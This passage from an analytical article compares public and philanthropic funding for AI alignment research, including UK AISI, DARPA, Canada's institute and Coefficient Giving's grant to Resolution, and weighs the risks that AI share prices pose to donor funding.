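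The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly called on DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, but it attached no budget. DARPA already had related programs. AI Quantified, begun in 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, and SABER develops ways for a red team to attack military AI. It is hard to tell whether the plan led DARPA to spend more than it would have anyway.

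The plan also favored subjects that the labs already work on. A DARPA program could still produce independent tests and tools that anyone can use. It would do little for agent foundations, though the mathematical side of AI Quantified may contribute to learning theory.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in July that total federal science funding is set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The pledged $5 billion is for using AI in science, and it comes out of the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Little of it is likely to pay for making AI safe, and it could leave those agencies with less for everything else. When members of Congress asked about nearly $1 billion in National Science Foundation grants that the administration had held up, Kratsios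 was not aware of the details.

A proposed rule would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which proposals get federal money. According to Kovac, Kratsios defended it by saying too few grants now aim at groundbreaking ideas. His argument resembles the case for ARPA-style managers, but an appointee whose job depends on the administration has different reasons for overruling a reviewer. A researcher who studies the dangers of an industry the administration favors could reasonably worry about those reasons.

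### Smaller public funders

Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, starting in 2024. That averages C$10 million a year, which is not much for an institute that has to cover many kinds of risk. Still, five years is a long commitment by the standards of this field, and CIFAR, which runs the institute's program for outside researchers, tends to renew its programs. CIFAR kept neural network research going when it was unfashionable. According to the UK government, both the institute and CIFAR back the Alignment Project.

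Australia announced A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute in 2025. Singapore put S$50 million into a research center on digital trust in 2022 and made the center its AI safety institute in 2024. Neither country reserved the money for alignment. A small country can contribute more by supporting a few good theorists for ten years than by copying UK AISI's tests, because institutes that test the same models will learn many of the same things.

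### One large private grant

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, worth up to $160 million, is much larger than any of these sums. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The firm part alone is about three times the Alignment Project's total of £27 million (roughly $36 million). Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, is also $36 million.

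Resolution says that Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project took more than six months from opening to announcing its winners. The comparison is a bit unfair to UK AISI, which ran an open competition while Coefficient considered a single proposal from people with long records. The institute also considered researchers who were unknown in the alignment field. But philanthropists can run open competitions as well as make quick individual grants. Coefficient has also run open calls, including one in early 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research.

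None of the conditional money depends on early research results, so the founders can abandon an approach without losing the second installment. That would be an advantage under Manso's theory. But the founders do have a reason to hire fast, and they want the senior researchers whom public institutes struggle to keep. The grant also includes a small budget that Resolution can pass on to others, which might partly make up for the researchers it hires away.

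How long the money lasts depends on how fast Resolution grows. If it employs 60 people at $450,000 each per year, including overheads, the committed $108 million would cover them for four years. Computing costs will shorten that, because Resolution wants to use AI systems heavily to produce and check theory, though it plans no large training runs. Coefficient is its only funder for now. Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources after showing that this partly automated research works, so its early results will matter a great deal to later fundraising.

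Philanthropic funding has been far from steady, though it has mostly risen recently. By Transformer's estimate, the Resolution grant is about 13 times what Coefficient gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the Alignment Project opened. Because one foundation's change of mind can make the field grow this fast, the field can also shrink quickly.

### Where the donors' money comes from

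Most of Coefficient's money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was also an early investor in Anthropic. The next donors' money will depend much more directly on AI companies. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many of its employees have promised shares to charity. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

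Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because there are few chances to sell them. A stock listing gives them a public price and a ready market. Founders and employees usually have to wait up to six months after the listing before they can sell their shares and donate the proceeds, or give the shares to a foundation to sell. A listing can therefore turn a years-old pledge into grants within months.

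Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. One percent of that would pay for 11 programs the size of the Alignment Project every year. But the projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned listings, and it covers every cause the new donors might choose.

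A fall in share prices would cut new grants by a much larger percentage than it cut donors' wealth. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion in AI shares and $200 million in other assets, and spends 5 percent of the total, or $60 million, each year. It has already promised $25 million of this to existing projects, which leaves $35 million for new ones. If the AI shares lose 60 percent of their value, the foundation's assets fall by half to $600 million, and its annual spending falls to $30 million. After keeping its promises, it has $5 million for new projects, a cut of 86 percent. Researchers with grants might barely notice at first, but those whose grants were about to end would have serious trouble finding new funding.

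Philanthropic funding has been disrupted before. When technology shares fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy cut that year's planned giving to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the FTX Future Fund, which had become a major supporter of AI safety within a year. Its staff resigned, and many researchers never received the money they had been promised. Some who had been paid worried they would have to return the money.

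The effect on alignment would also depend on why the shares fell. If AI progress had stalled, alignment research would be less urgent, and the labs would have less money to outbid others for researchers, so each dollar of a foundation's smaller budget would pay for more research. But shares could also fall because the labs lost customers to cheap open-weight models, or because an AI system had caused a disaster. In either case, the need for alignment research would be at least as great as before, while funding for it shrank.

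The table compares the main sources. The sums are not equivalent, since the institutes' budgets pay for much besides alignment.

| Source | Size | Speed | Duration | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's core budget | £66 million a year | Already in place | Pledge to 2030, with conditions | Ministers; labs' cooperation |
| UK AISI's extra money | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Not specified | Ministers |
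| Alignment Project | £27 million | More than six months to awards | One round so far | Governments, charities and labs |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | In stages | Mid-2024 to late 2027 | ARIA's own priorities |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Several months to awards | Two rounds, apparently not renewed | Congress and one foundation |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Already in place | Five years | Ministers |
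| Coefficient's grant to Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Six weeks | Not specified | One foundation, with wealth from technology |
| Expected AI philanthropy | About $40 billion a year for all causes | Not yet available | Unknown | Stock listings and share prices |

### Does philanthropy make public grants unnecessary?

The case for leaving alignment to donors is stronger than it was two years ago. Coefficient can make larger grants than UK AISI has made, in far less time, and it doesn't have to explain failed projects to voters. With donors this active, public money might also fund work that would have been funded anyway. A government that only copied the Resolution grant would probably do little besides raise salaries.

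Philanthropists still leave gaps, some of which result from how foundations work. A foundation can fund an excellent team generously, but it has less reason to pay for university posts that will train students for 30 years. It also cannot pass a law giving researchers access to models, or provide ministers with their own expert staff.

Having one dominant donor is risky even if that donor is wise. If Coefficient's staff think an approach is hopeless, researchers who favor it have few other places to ask for money, just as they would in a country with a single program manager for AI safety. Researchers may also hesitate to ask a donor who holds Anthropic shares to fund a study that could lower the value of those shares. The funder and the company look even closer because Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025.

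Public grants remain useful, but they would probably add more by paying for beginners, replication and studies of products already on sale than by competing with Coefficient for well-known theorists. The Alignment Project partly did this when it recruited economists and physicists who already had university jobs.

### Are governments the only independent source?

A charity can offer research money that does not rise and fall with the commercial labs if it stops depending on one company. Supporters of public funding sometimes argue that only a government can do this. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute got its endowment by selling Hughes Aircraft, an American military contractor, to General Motors in 1985, and its funding for biologists has not depended on the aircraft business since.

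AI donors could do the same. A foundation that spends 4 percent of its assets each year needs $900 million to fund an Alignment Project every year, more or less forever. That is less than 3 percent of what Berger expects AI wealth to add in a single year. The donors would have to sell their shares soon after a listing and invest the proceeds elsewhere. Many will be reluctant, because they expect the shares to rise or because they think AI will transform the world so soon that an endowment is pointless. If AI does transform the world that soon, they should spend the money now, and a promise of steady funding in 2040 is worth very little.

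Governments are less independent of the labs than they look. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped pay for the Alignment Project. Britain is putting £100 million into its new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury. If those companies got into trouble, the lab could lose a large part of its planned resources. The same package adds £60 million to a fund that invests directly in British AI companies, so the government is acquiring a stake in the industry it has to watch, though not in frontier labs.

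UK AISI also needs the labs to let it test their models, and steady public money alone can't make it less dependent on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made the institute's work possible, and that both need protection. It recommends legal powers over model access, which would reduce that dependence.

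A crash in AI shares would also reduce the Treasury's tax revenue. It would affect publicly funded research more slowly, though, and the government would have more choice about whether to cut funding, since it can borrow to keep a £66 million institute open and a foundation with worthless shares cannot. But a government cannot easily promise that its successor will make the same choice. American researchers would have been better off with foundation money than with a federal grant in 2025, whereas in 2022 the people relying on FTX money were the ones who needed government support.
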